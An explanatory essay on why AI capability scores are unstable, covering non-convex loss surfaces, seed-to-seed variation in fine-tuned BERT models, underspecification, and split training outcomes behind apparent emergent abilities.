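# The non-convexity of AI behaviour and the instability of capability measurements

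## What a capability score measures and what non-convexity means

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, for example that it can translate contracts or that it cannot plan a cyberattack. Developers, customers and regulators mostly infer such claims from scores, each the result of one test. This inference is harder for learned systems, because a small change to the system or the test often changes the behaviour a lot. A system may succeed in two situations and fail in one that seems to lie between them. Mathematicians call a shape with such gaps or bumps non-convex, and the word loosely describes this behaviour too.

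### How training and testing produce a score

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampling program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Training begins with random weights. The training program feeds in a batch of examples and computes the loss, a measure of how far the predictions were from the right answers. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, adjusts the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two training runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights.

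To test the finished model, an evaluator takes a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, turns each question into a prompt, collects the outputs and reports the share that are right. That takes a lot of decisions. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, lists them as the choice of items, the format of the prompts, the way the evaluator queries the model and the way the outputs get their marks. Add the model itself, and a score is a function of four things:

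The score S(w, p, D, c) is the share of the items in D that a model with weights w gets right when the evaluator words them according to p and runs the test under conditions c.

- The weights, w. Retraining with a new seed changes them, and so does fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data.
- The wording, p. This covers the instructions and the prompt format, meaning the layout of a question (separators, capitals, spacing, option labels) as distinct from its content.
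- The items, D. A new name or number in an arithmetic problem makes a new item. For a program that plays a board game, the positions that its opponents create are the items.
- The run conditions, c. These are everything else: the sampling settings, the number of attempts, how long the model may reason, the marking rule, and the harness, which is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools and passes on its actions.

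The run conditions are easy to overlook. Evaluators often set the temperature, which controls how much chance goes into picking a token, to zero to try to get identical outputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs vary even then, for instance because of how a provider groups requests into batches. It also warns that two companies can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, because one stores the weights at lower precision or allows less text per request.

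The boundary between a model and its test conditions is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in their philosophical analysis *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count only the weights and architecture as the model. They treat everything else, even the program that splits text into tokens, as background conditions. But they add that software evaluators keep the same in every test can sensibly be counted as part of the model, and that a sufficiently complex harness arguably creates a new model. So "the model" in "the model scored 60%" can refer to different things. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a capability claim without a description of the test set-up is really a claim about that set-up.

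### Two senses of non-convexity

The loss surface is a landscape whose height at each setting of the weights is the loss, and training moves downhill on it. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reduces the many-dimensional case to one dimension by defining f as convex if, for every pair of points x and y, the slice g(λ) = f((1 − λ)x + λy) is convex in λ. A landscape with two valleys fails this test, unlike a bowl.

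The smallest useful example has a single weight w and the loss (w² − 1)², which is 0 at w = −1 and w = 1 but 1 at w = 0. The slope is 4w(w² − 1), and each training step subtracts a tenth of the slope from w. A run that starts at w = 0.5 moves to 0.65, 0.80 and 0.92, and eventually settles at 1. A run that starts at −0.5 settles at −1. Both runs reach zero loss, but averaging their final weights gives w = 0, the point with the highest loss on the line between them. Ainsworth and colleagues measure this with the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between two sets of weights minus the average loss at its two ends. The barrier in this example is 1.

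The loss surface alone doesn't determine whether the two runs behave differently. Suppose the model's output for an input x is w²x, and the training target is 1 when x is 1. The squared error is then (w² − 1)², and the solutions w = 1 and w = −1 give the same output for every input, so the choice of seed doesn't affect behaviour. Now suppose the output is wx, and the training target is for the square of the output to be 1 when x is 1. The loss is again (w² − 1)², but the choice of seed now changes the sign of every output except the one at zero. For x = 3, one run outputs 3 and the other −3.

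Real networks have a lot of harmless non-convexity. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, gives a different point on the loss surface but the same function. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^55,109 such reorderings for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) shows that in networks with another symmetry, where one layer can scale up while the next scales down, the barrier between two solutions can be arbitrarily large. For example, if a network with weights (a, b) outputs abx and the target is x, then (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both solve the problem perfectly, but the weights halfway between them multiply the input by about 25.5.

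Ainsworth and colleagues then tested how much of the non-convexity comes only from the order of a network's units. They reordered the units of one trained network to match another and, for two ResNets trained independently on a set of small images, the barrier between them vanished. This gave some support to the conjecture that the loss surface has nearly a single basin once reorderings are accounted for. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that the evidence supports only the claim that each pair of networks has some reordering that connects it, not that a single reordering connects a network to all the others at once. A non-convex surface therefore does not by itself make behaviour unstable. Experiments are needed to find out whether the remaining barriers go with differences in behaviour, and one measure for this is the convexity gap.

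The second sense concerns sets. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Imagine a system that succeeds on every input in [0, 1] and in [2, 3] and fails everywhere between. An evaluator who tests it at 0, 1, 2 and 3 records a score of 100%, although the system fails on a third of the range. Further tests at 0.5 and 2.5 would add to the evaluator's confidence, and only a test between 1 and 2 would find the gap.

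"Non-convexity" is an exact term for the loss surface and a loose name for this wider fact about behaviour. Prompts do not lie on a number line, so there is no defined midpoint between a question about contracts and a question about negligence. A gap in behaviour can also arise without a non-convex surface. Fitting a straight line to a curve by least squares is a convex problem, yet the fitted line is accurate near the two places where it crosses the curve and wrong between them. Only the warning about interpolation carries over from the geometry to behaviour.

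A related term is jaggedness, an uneven profile of strengths compared with people's. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives an example using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of a human expert group on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but 1.02 below the human average on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human averages, so its profile was smoother. The paper presents the two tasks only as an illustration, but they show that a new model can close a gap that an old one had. Jaggedness is coarser than the gap at 1.5, since it compares whole fields and the gap may separate two nearly identical questions.

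### Four claims that a score may support

People use capability scores to support at least four claims, each of which needs different evidence: that a model did something once, that it does it on average, that it does it reliably, and that it cannot do it.

A single transcript proves that a system did something once, which is weaker evidence of an ability than it looks. Harding and Sharadin imagine telling a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asking for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but nobody would conclude that it can add. They also describe a program that picks every token at random. It could produce any text by luck, but almost no capability claim is true of it. Their remedy is to perturb the question, which means changing it slightly in a way that has a known effect on the right answer. A system that is adding will change its answer if 23 is replaced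 with 24, but not if the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus".

Benchmarks support the claim about averages most directly, though only for the mix of items in the benchmark. A system can average 80% by being right four times in five on every item, or by always being right on four fifths of the items and always wrong on the rest. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) objects to averages for this reason. It argues that a capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which one measures by finding the force at which the glass breaks, not by counting the share of glasses that broke in some collection of accidents. They propose measuring p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the task (such as the number of digits in a sum) and properties θ of the system. They hope that such curves will also let evaluators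 extrapolate from safe tasks to dangerous ones. Their definition seems right, but the extrapolation works only if the curve is well behaved beyond the tested range, and a system with a gap at 1.5 is a counterexample.

A claim of reliability means that the model succeeds across the whole range of relevant items and conditions, including the awkward ones. How far it differs from the other claims depends on how the evaluator combines repeated attempts. Suppose a model solves a task with probability 0.3, independently each time, and gets ten attempts. Its average is 0.30, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, and its chance of ten successes is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. All three numbers describe the same behaviour. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to choose the statistic by purpose, using mean accuracy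 for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. For a dangerous capability, the worst case may be a single success.

The claim that a model cannot do a task covers every wording and every set of run conditions, including those that nobody has tried. One success refutes the claim, while failures are evidence for it but never prove it. If a model fails 300 independent attempts, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its chance of success is below about 1%, but only for that prompt, those tools and those settings. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a demonstrated success sets a lower bound on capability, but a failed test sets no upper bound. This is because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation (the effort to get a model to show its full ability, by prompting,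 tools or fine-tuning) was the best possible.

Their example is old but hard to dispute. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When the Naptime project ran the same model in a different harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who had taken the 5% to mean that the model could barely exploit these flaws would have been badly wrong.

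Failed tests are still some evidence of safety, and regulators have to decide without proof. In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list what a developer must assume to conclude from failed tests that a system is not dangerous. The developer must assume that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant ways to do harm, that a system that fails the stand-in tasks would also fail the real ones, and that the elicitation was adequate. These assumptions might be defensible for misuse by people, because the evaluators only have to do better than the attackers and can have advantages such as fine-tuning access or a version of the model without safety training. That supports a narrower claim, roughly that nobody with less access than the evaluators will get the system to do harm. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations justify even this claim, and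 they see no way to justify the elicitation assumption for a system acting on its own.

### How people generalise from one answer

People who read a capability score usually infer more than it supports. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use one answer they have seen from a model to predict its other answers. They begin with two hypothetical models. One answers every arithmetic question and nothing else. The other also answers multivariable calculus questions, but fails at single-variable calculus. The second model is strictly better, yet it may do worse in use, because a person who has seen it handle the harder calculus will trust it with the easier kind.

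To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked survey respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. This gave 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Respondents did not change their estimates for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers steered later rounds towards pairs that would produce a change. The revisions followed a pattern that BERT, a small language model from 2018, could learn to predict moderately well. BERT's predicted probability of a change of belief averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one, so people seem more likely to generalise from a failure than from a success.

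Vafa and colleagues then compared these beliefs with the real answers of eight models. When a user would rely on a model at anything above 50% confidence, beliefs matched GPT-4's answers best, with a weighted accuracy of 0.569. When the user required 99% confidence, which penalised overconfidence far more heavily, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind the much smaller Alpaca at 0.392. The researchers' explanation is that good answers from a strong model make people overconfident about its other answers. This ranking is weaker evidence than the survey because the differences at the 99% threshold are small, the models are old, and the beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing one answer.

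## One hundred BERT models with the same score and different behaviour

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, 100 times, changing only the random seed. The models had nearly the same score on an ordinary test. On one simple kind of sentence outside that test, the worst model got every item wrong and the best got about two thirds right.

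### Two tests of the same models

The task was natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. The training examples came from the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference (MNLI) dataset. In MNLI, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The premise "okay well i live in Carrollton" is neutral towards "I have a house in Carrollton", presumably because the speaker might rent a flat.

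Every run started from the same pre-trained BERT weights. The researchers added a classifier, a small layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels, and fine-tuned the whole network with three passes through the data. The runs differed only in the classifier's initial weights and in the order of the training examples.

The seed made little difference on the first test, the MNLI development set. This is an in-distribution test, with 9,815 examples from the same source as the training data. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526, some of which are arguably mislabelled.

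The second test, HANS, is out-of-distribution. McCoy and other colleagues had built it earlier to catch models that use one of three shortcuts:

- Lexical overlap: assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. A model that does this will say that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" then entails "The actor danced".
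- Constituent: assume that a premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" then entails "The artist slept".

HANS contains examples where each shortcut gives the right answer and examples where it gives the wrong one. It has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing gives 50%. The models varied most on the examples where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. Accuracy there ran from 5% to 55%, and the five subcategories look like this:

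| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
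| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

The top row is the subject-object swap, where scores ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, so a model that scores 0% is applying the wrong rule every time. The best score is only modestly better than guessing, so no run mastered the swap. The seed seems to have determined how heavily a model relied on the shortcut, but it made no difference to the passives in the bottom row, which practically every model got wrong.

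Earlier experiments had found similar variation, but on artificial tasks whose training data deliberately left out certain cases. MNLI is natural text with no such deliberate omissions, so this result is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the set-up. McCoy and colleagues also suspected that they had underestimated the variation, because all their runs started from the same pre-trained BERT.

### Basins on the loss surface

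McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the loss surface has many local minima that are equally attractive to the training process, so the initial weights and data order determine which one a run reaches. They did not examine the surface itself, but *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) did, using the same 100 models.

Their basic tool is interpolation. Given two models with weights θ_A and θ_B, they compute a mixture of every weight,

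θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

and measure the loss of the mixed model as α goes from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models lie in the same basin, at least along that line. If it rises, the researchers measure the barrier height, a variant of the loss barrier of Ainsworth and colleagues:

BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − (αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B))],

where L is the loss. The part in round brackets is the height at α of a straight line drawn between the two end losses, where Ainsworth and colleagues used their plain average.

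Barrier height can miss a bump if both models sit some way up the sides of their valleys. Suppose that the loss at five evenly spaced points between two models is 1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 1. The curve never rises above the line that joins its ends, at height 1, so the barrier height is 0. But there are clearly two valleys with a ridge between them. Juneja and colleagues therefore define the convexity gap as the largest barrier on any part of the line:

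CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over γ and β of BH(θ(γ), θ(β)), with γ and β between 0 and 1.

In the example, the barrier from the second point to the fourth is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is also the convexity gap. The gap is zero if the loss is convex along the line.

The researchers estimated this gap for every pair of models from the loss on 512 MNLI validation examples, measured at steps of one tenth along each line. They then grouped models with small gaps, without using any HANS data, and found two clusters, one of 88 models and one of 12. Average accuracy on the misleading lexical-overlap examples in HANS was 30.1% in the larger cluster and 9.6% in the smaller.

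Juneja and colleagues interpret the clusters as two strategies. Models in the small cluster treat a sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words, while those in the large cluster use grammatical structure. Using structure isn't always an advantage, because it also lets models learn the constituent shortcut. The small cluster tended to do better on examples where that shortcut fails, apparently because its models had not learned enough about phrases to be misled by it.

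Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for where in the network the models' strategies diverge. They took the ten models that did best on the lexical-overlap examples and the ten that did worst, joined the early layers of one model to the late layers of another, and tested the combinations on MNLI. Joining a good model to a bad one reduced accuracy by almost nothing if the join came early, but by a lot once the first model supplied more than about three quarters of the layers. The two groups therefore seem to process sentences similarly until near the end of the network.

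Juneja and colleagues also tried the reordering method of Ainsworth and colleagues on the BERT models to check whether the barriers came only from the order of the units, and found that the units already matched. They may have missed a reordering that would have removed the barriers, but the barriers between these models coincided with real differences in behaviour.

The researchers also tested whether models with the cruder strategy would switch if they trained for longer. They used a different task, in which BERT decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. As fine-tuning went on, models near the centre of a cluster moved further into it, while some models near the edge of the cruder cluster drifted towards the better one. So training traps some runs in a basin, and its early stages may already indicate where a run will end. The basin is not completely enclosed,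 though, because the researchers could connect a good and a bad model by a curved path along which the MNLI loss stayed nearly constant.

The basins probably explain a minority of McCoy's result. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points within the larger cluster, against 12 points across all 100 models. The cluster averages and standard deviations imply that cluster membership accounts for about 30% of the variance in accuracy on the lexical-overlap examples. A model's exact position relative to the two clusters predicts its accuracy better than membership alone, but far from perfectly.

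There are other reasons for caution, most of which Juneja and colleagues report themselves:

- The clusters also differ slightly on MNLI itself (84.4% against 83.9%), so part of the difference may be general quality.
- The plain distance between two sets of weights predicts behaviour about as well as the convexity gap does, so the barriers may not be the cause.
- On the Quora task the clusters differ by only about one point on the out-of-distribution test (43.6 against 42.4 on F1, a measure that combines missed duplicates and false alarms).
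- RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pre-training, showed no clear clusters and did better on the lexical-overlap examples.

In another experiment, the researchers first trained the classifier alone with BERT frozen. This is a convex problem, so every run reached about the same solution before full fine-tuning began. The barriers shrank and the clusters mostly disappeared, but the spread of behaviour on the lexical-overlap examples changed only slightly. This suggests that the basins were not the main source of the variation.

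### Lucky seeds on CIFAR-10

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, for 0, 4, 16 or 64 passes through the training data. He repeated each setting 60,000 times with different seeds. After 64 passes, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. That gap is large for CIFAR-10, where the two leading methods have been less than one point apart for most of the benchmark's history.

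To find out whether the lucky seeds had produced better models, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. Networks that were really better should do well on both. After 64 training passes, the networks that did well on one half hardly did better than the rest on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second, so choosing the best seed would have raised the reported score without improving the model.

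This happens because a network's errors on different images are nearly independent. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the runs and another by 60.7%. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the runs (0.362 × 0.607) should get both right, and 21.83% did. Each run behaves as if it tossed a separate weighted coin for every image. Some runs get more heads than others, but that doesn't predict how they will do on the next set of images. Jordan calculated that such coin tosses would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points across runs, and the actual standard deviation was 0.149. After removing this noise, he estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images varied by only 0.033 points from run to run.

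Among networks trained for only four passes, accuracy on unlimited images had a standard deviation of 0.52 points, so some really were better than others. Training to completion removed most of that difference.

The networks still differed from one another. In a related experiment, Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training and compared the result with an unaltered run from the same seed. After 128 passes over the training data, the two networks disagreed on an average of 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. So almost any change at the start, however small, is enough to produce a different network. Changing the seed affects which images a network gets wrong but has little effect on how many.

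### How the two results fit together

Jordan reports two exceptions to his conclusion. The first is unstable fine-tuning. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a small dataset of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases. After removing the noise from the finite test set, he estimated that the real variation had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller BERT and 2.08 for the larger. With the larger one, some runs went badly wrong, and choosing the best of several seeds was worthwhile.

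His second exception is distribution shift, where the test data come from a different source than the training data. He trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their real accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on new images of the same kind, 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects, and about 0.18 points on two other shifted sets. Jordan does not know why shift has this effect.

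McCoy's models were the smaller BERT, which was fairly stable in Jordan's experiment, although on a different dataset. The second exception most likely covers them, since HANS is a shifted test. The two studies agree on in-distribution results. Two of McCoy's models disagreed on 6.9% of the MNLI examples. If their errors were independent, that much disagreement would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.19 points, and the best and worst of 100 runs would typically be just under one point apart. They were actually 1.2 points apart. Most of the variation on MNLI could therefore be the test-set noise that Jordan describes. The rest could be a small real difference between models, which fits the half-point gap between Juneja's two clusters.

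Such noise could not explain the variation on the subject-object swaps. Independent errors would give a standard deviation of 17 points only on a test with fewer than ten items, and HANS has many more items of each type.

Shift alone doesn't explain the size of the effect either, as 17 points is more than 60 times what Jordan found with sketches. A likely reason is that all the swap sentences in HANS follow one pattern, so a model that relies on word overlap gets them all wrong, while one that relies on it less gets many of them right. Errors on different sentences are therefore not independent. Jordan proves that the real variance in accuracy between runs equals the average covariance between errors on pairs of examples, so it is large when many examples tend to be right or wrong together. A set of varied photographs or sketches has few groups of examples like this. The seed should therefore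 matter most when a test isolates one rule that some runs learned and others didn't, as a test for a specific ability does.

### Underspecification

The general explanation for these results is that the training data and the ordinary test don't fully determine a model's behaviour. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on in-distribution data. Only some of those models may behave properly on other data. The procedure has no means of selecting them, so arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which model it returns.

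Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people infect others, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, nearly everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Data from this period can be used to estimate only this difference, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2.5 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 6%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D. The forecasts were arbitrary even though the model's assumptions were correct, since the data came from a simulation of the same kind of epidemic.

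They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. For example, one system for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Those marks helped on the training data, so any good learner would use them. Every seed should therefore produce the same defect, whereas an underspecified procedure produces defects that differ from seed to seed. McCoy's results seem to include both patterns, because every model failed on the passives but only some failed completely on the swaps.

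Underspecification can occur even when the loss surface is convex. If the only training example requires x + y to equal 2, the squared error is convex, but it is zero everywhere on the line through (0, 2) and (2, 0), and x − y varies along that line. Equally good solutions can therefore lie in separate basins or along the flat floor of a single basin. Differences within a basin may be why Juneja's clusters account for only part of the variation in BERT.

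To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrain a model with several seeds, confirm that the ordinary scores match, and then compare the models on stress tests, which probe for a specific behaviour. They trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's ordinary accuracy did not predict how well it would do on the pixelated images. A larger classifier pre-trained on far more data was more accurate on every stress test, but the standard deviation across seeds still reached 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

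The same pattern appeared in ten classifiers of retinal images, which varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from their training data. It also appeared in language models. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models did about equally well, correlating with human judgements at 0.87 to 0.90. But they differed in how far they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between a model's associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. D'Amour and colleagues also reproduced McCoy and colleagues' finding and confirmed their suspicion that the pre-training seed matters too.

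### Which capability claims the seed weakens

Each of McCoy's 100 models has fixed weights. The classifier picks the most probable label without sampling, so a model that gets 66% of the swaps right should get the same ones right if tested again. Variance between seeds adds no uncertainty to that model's score, so an evaluator who wants to know whether it can handle swaps can test it on swaps and ignore the other 99 models.

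Claims about a training method are much weaker. "BERT fine-tuned on MNLI cannot tell subjects from objects" would have looked well supported to someone whose run happened to score 0%, but another run of the same method would have undermined it. The run that scored 66% shows that the method can produce a model that scores that high, but the average was 19%, so it usually doesn't. Comparisons between methods are weaker still. If two methods were equally good and both varied as much as BERT did on swaps, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 24 points, and a researcher could easily mistake that variation for an effect of architecture.

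A claim about a future model has the same weakness, because a developer who retrains with the same recipe gets a new set of weights. Going by Jordan's results, in-distribution scores should carry over well. Behaviour under shift may not, so a developer who found that last year's model did not use some shortcut would have to check the new one. This matters for large language models because developers can rarely afford to repeat a full training run with another seed. We can't estimate how large the variation would be from the BERT figures, since BERT is tiny by current standards and the RoBERTa result suggests that longer pre-training affects the amount of variation.

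If the only evidence about a finished model is an in-distribution score, any claim about its behaviour elsewhere is a guess, because a model that scores about 84% on MNLI could score 0% or 66% on subject-object swaps. This would be true even if nobody had ever trained a second model. Retraining exposes the problem and shows which behaviours the training data left open, and evaluators ought to test those behaviours directly.

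A model's score can also mislead if the developer picked the model as the best of many seeds. If the differences between seeds' scores are test-set noise, the best score is inflated. In Jordan's experiment with the smaller BERT, the top 15% of seeds on the validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data. For the larger BERT, the best seeds had a real advantage. A fresh test set can distinguish the two cases, because only a real advantage carries over to it.

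When making claims about a method, researchers can account for differences between runs by averaging the scores and reporting how much they vary. This works well when the scores cluster around the average. For some abilities, though, the scores form two separate groups, and almost no run produces a model that scores near the average.

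## Abilities that appear in some training runs and not in others

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of copies of the same small models and found such split results on several tasks. They think this explains some well-known cases in which a model surprisingly had an ability that slightly smaller models seemed to lack. In their view, the chance that a training run produces the ability often rises gradually with model size, but the ability seems to appear suddenly because researchers usually train only one model of each size.

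### Two clusters on an addition task

Their main task was adding long numbers. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on sums with 40. An answer counted as correct only if every digit matched. To make the task learnable, they had the models write their answers backwards, starting with the last digit, and added symbols to the text to show which digits belonged together.

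Zhao and colleagues trained each size of model with 200 different seeds, varying the size by changing the number of layers and the number of attention heads in each layer. (An attention head is the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on.) None of the smallest models could add 40-digit numbers. At many larger sizes the results formed two clusters, with some runs getting a large share of the sums right and others almost none. More runs succeeded as model size increased, but some failed even at the largest sizes. Since every model had trained until it stopped improving on shorter sums, a test on those shorter sums would probably not have distinguished the two groups.

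The high cluster appeared abruptly, once a model had three layers or two heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs at that size still failed, and the most common result jumped only at a larger size. A researcher with one run per size would probably have mistaken that larger size for the minimum.

On a companion task, counting from one number to another, they plotted accuracy against model size separately for each seed. The curve for seed 93 jumped suddenly, while the curve for seed 205 rose fairly steadily. The same seed number gives unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each point is in effect a separate random sample, and neither curve shows a property of its seed. Average accuracy on this task even fell for a while as the models got wider, because runs became less likely to succeed, although the successful runs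 kept improving.

### How gradual odds produce a sudden jump

Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%. If the chance of success is p, the mean score over many runs is 90p + 5(1 − p), and the most common score is 90% if p is above one half and 5% if it is below.

| Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score | Chance that three runs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22% | 5% | 51% |
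| 0.4 | 39% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 56% | 90% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 90% | 1% |

If models that learn an ability score 90% on a test and models that don't score 5%, and the chance of learning it rises from 0.4 at one model size to 0.6 at another, the mean score rises by 17 points but the median score rises from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of seeing the score jump, a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of seeing it collapse, and a 48% chance of seeing no change.

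Training three models per size helps less than one might expect. The average of three runs can only be 5%, 33%, 62% or 90%, so it is a poor estimate of a true mean of 39%. About 22% of the time, all three runs fail, which would look like good evidence that models of this size can't do the task.

### Qwen2.5 and multiple-choice questions

Pretraining a large language model 80 times would be very expensive, so Zhao and colleagues instead started with existing models from the openly available Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole network further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question. For the model with 0.5 billion weights, they repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with new random weights each time.

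With 5% MMLU data, most of the models scored near 0%. Guessing would give 25%, so they were not even producing valid answers. With 10%, the runs split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around the guessing level or better. A larger model had much the same effect as more data: with 10% MMLU data, the version with 1.5 billion weights consistently reached the guessing level or better. (Zhao and colleagues give the number of runs for this version as 80 in their main text and 20 in an appendix.)

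The runs therefore differed mostly in their ability to answer in the required format. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, found something similar without replacing any layers. They pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights each, which averaged 25.9% on MMLU when they had to choose a letter. When the test instead compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the options, the average was 37.5%. It would have been false to claim that these models knew nothing about the subjects in MMLU, although the letter-choice scores from all ten runs seemed to support that claim.

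Replacing two layers also differs from training from scratch. The 80 runs shared everything else that Qwen2.5 had learned, which could make them more alike than independent runs would be. But replacing the layers may have created a bottleneck that ordinary pretraining doesn't have. The experiment shows that training runs of a real language model can split in this way, but the proportions probably don't carry over to normal training.

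### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Google's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2022) gives a good example, multi-digit addition in GPT-3. Models with 100 million to 13 billion weights all did about as well as chance, and the next size up did far better than extrapolating from them would have predicted.

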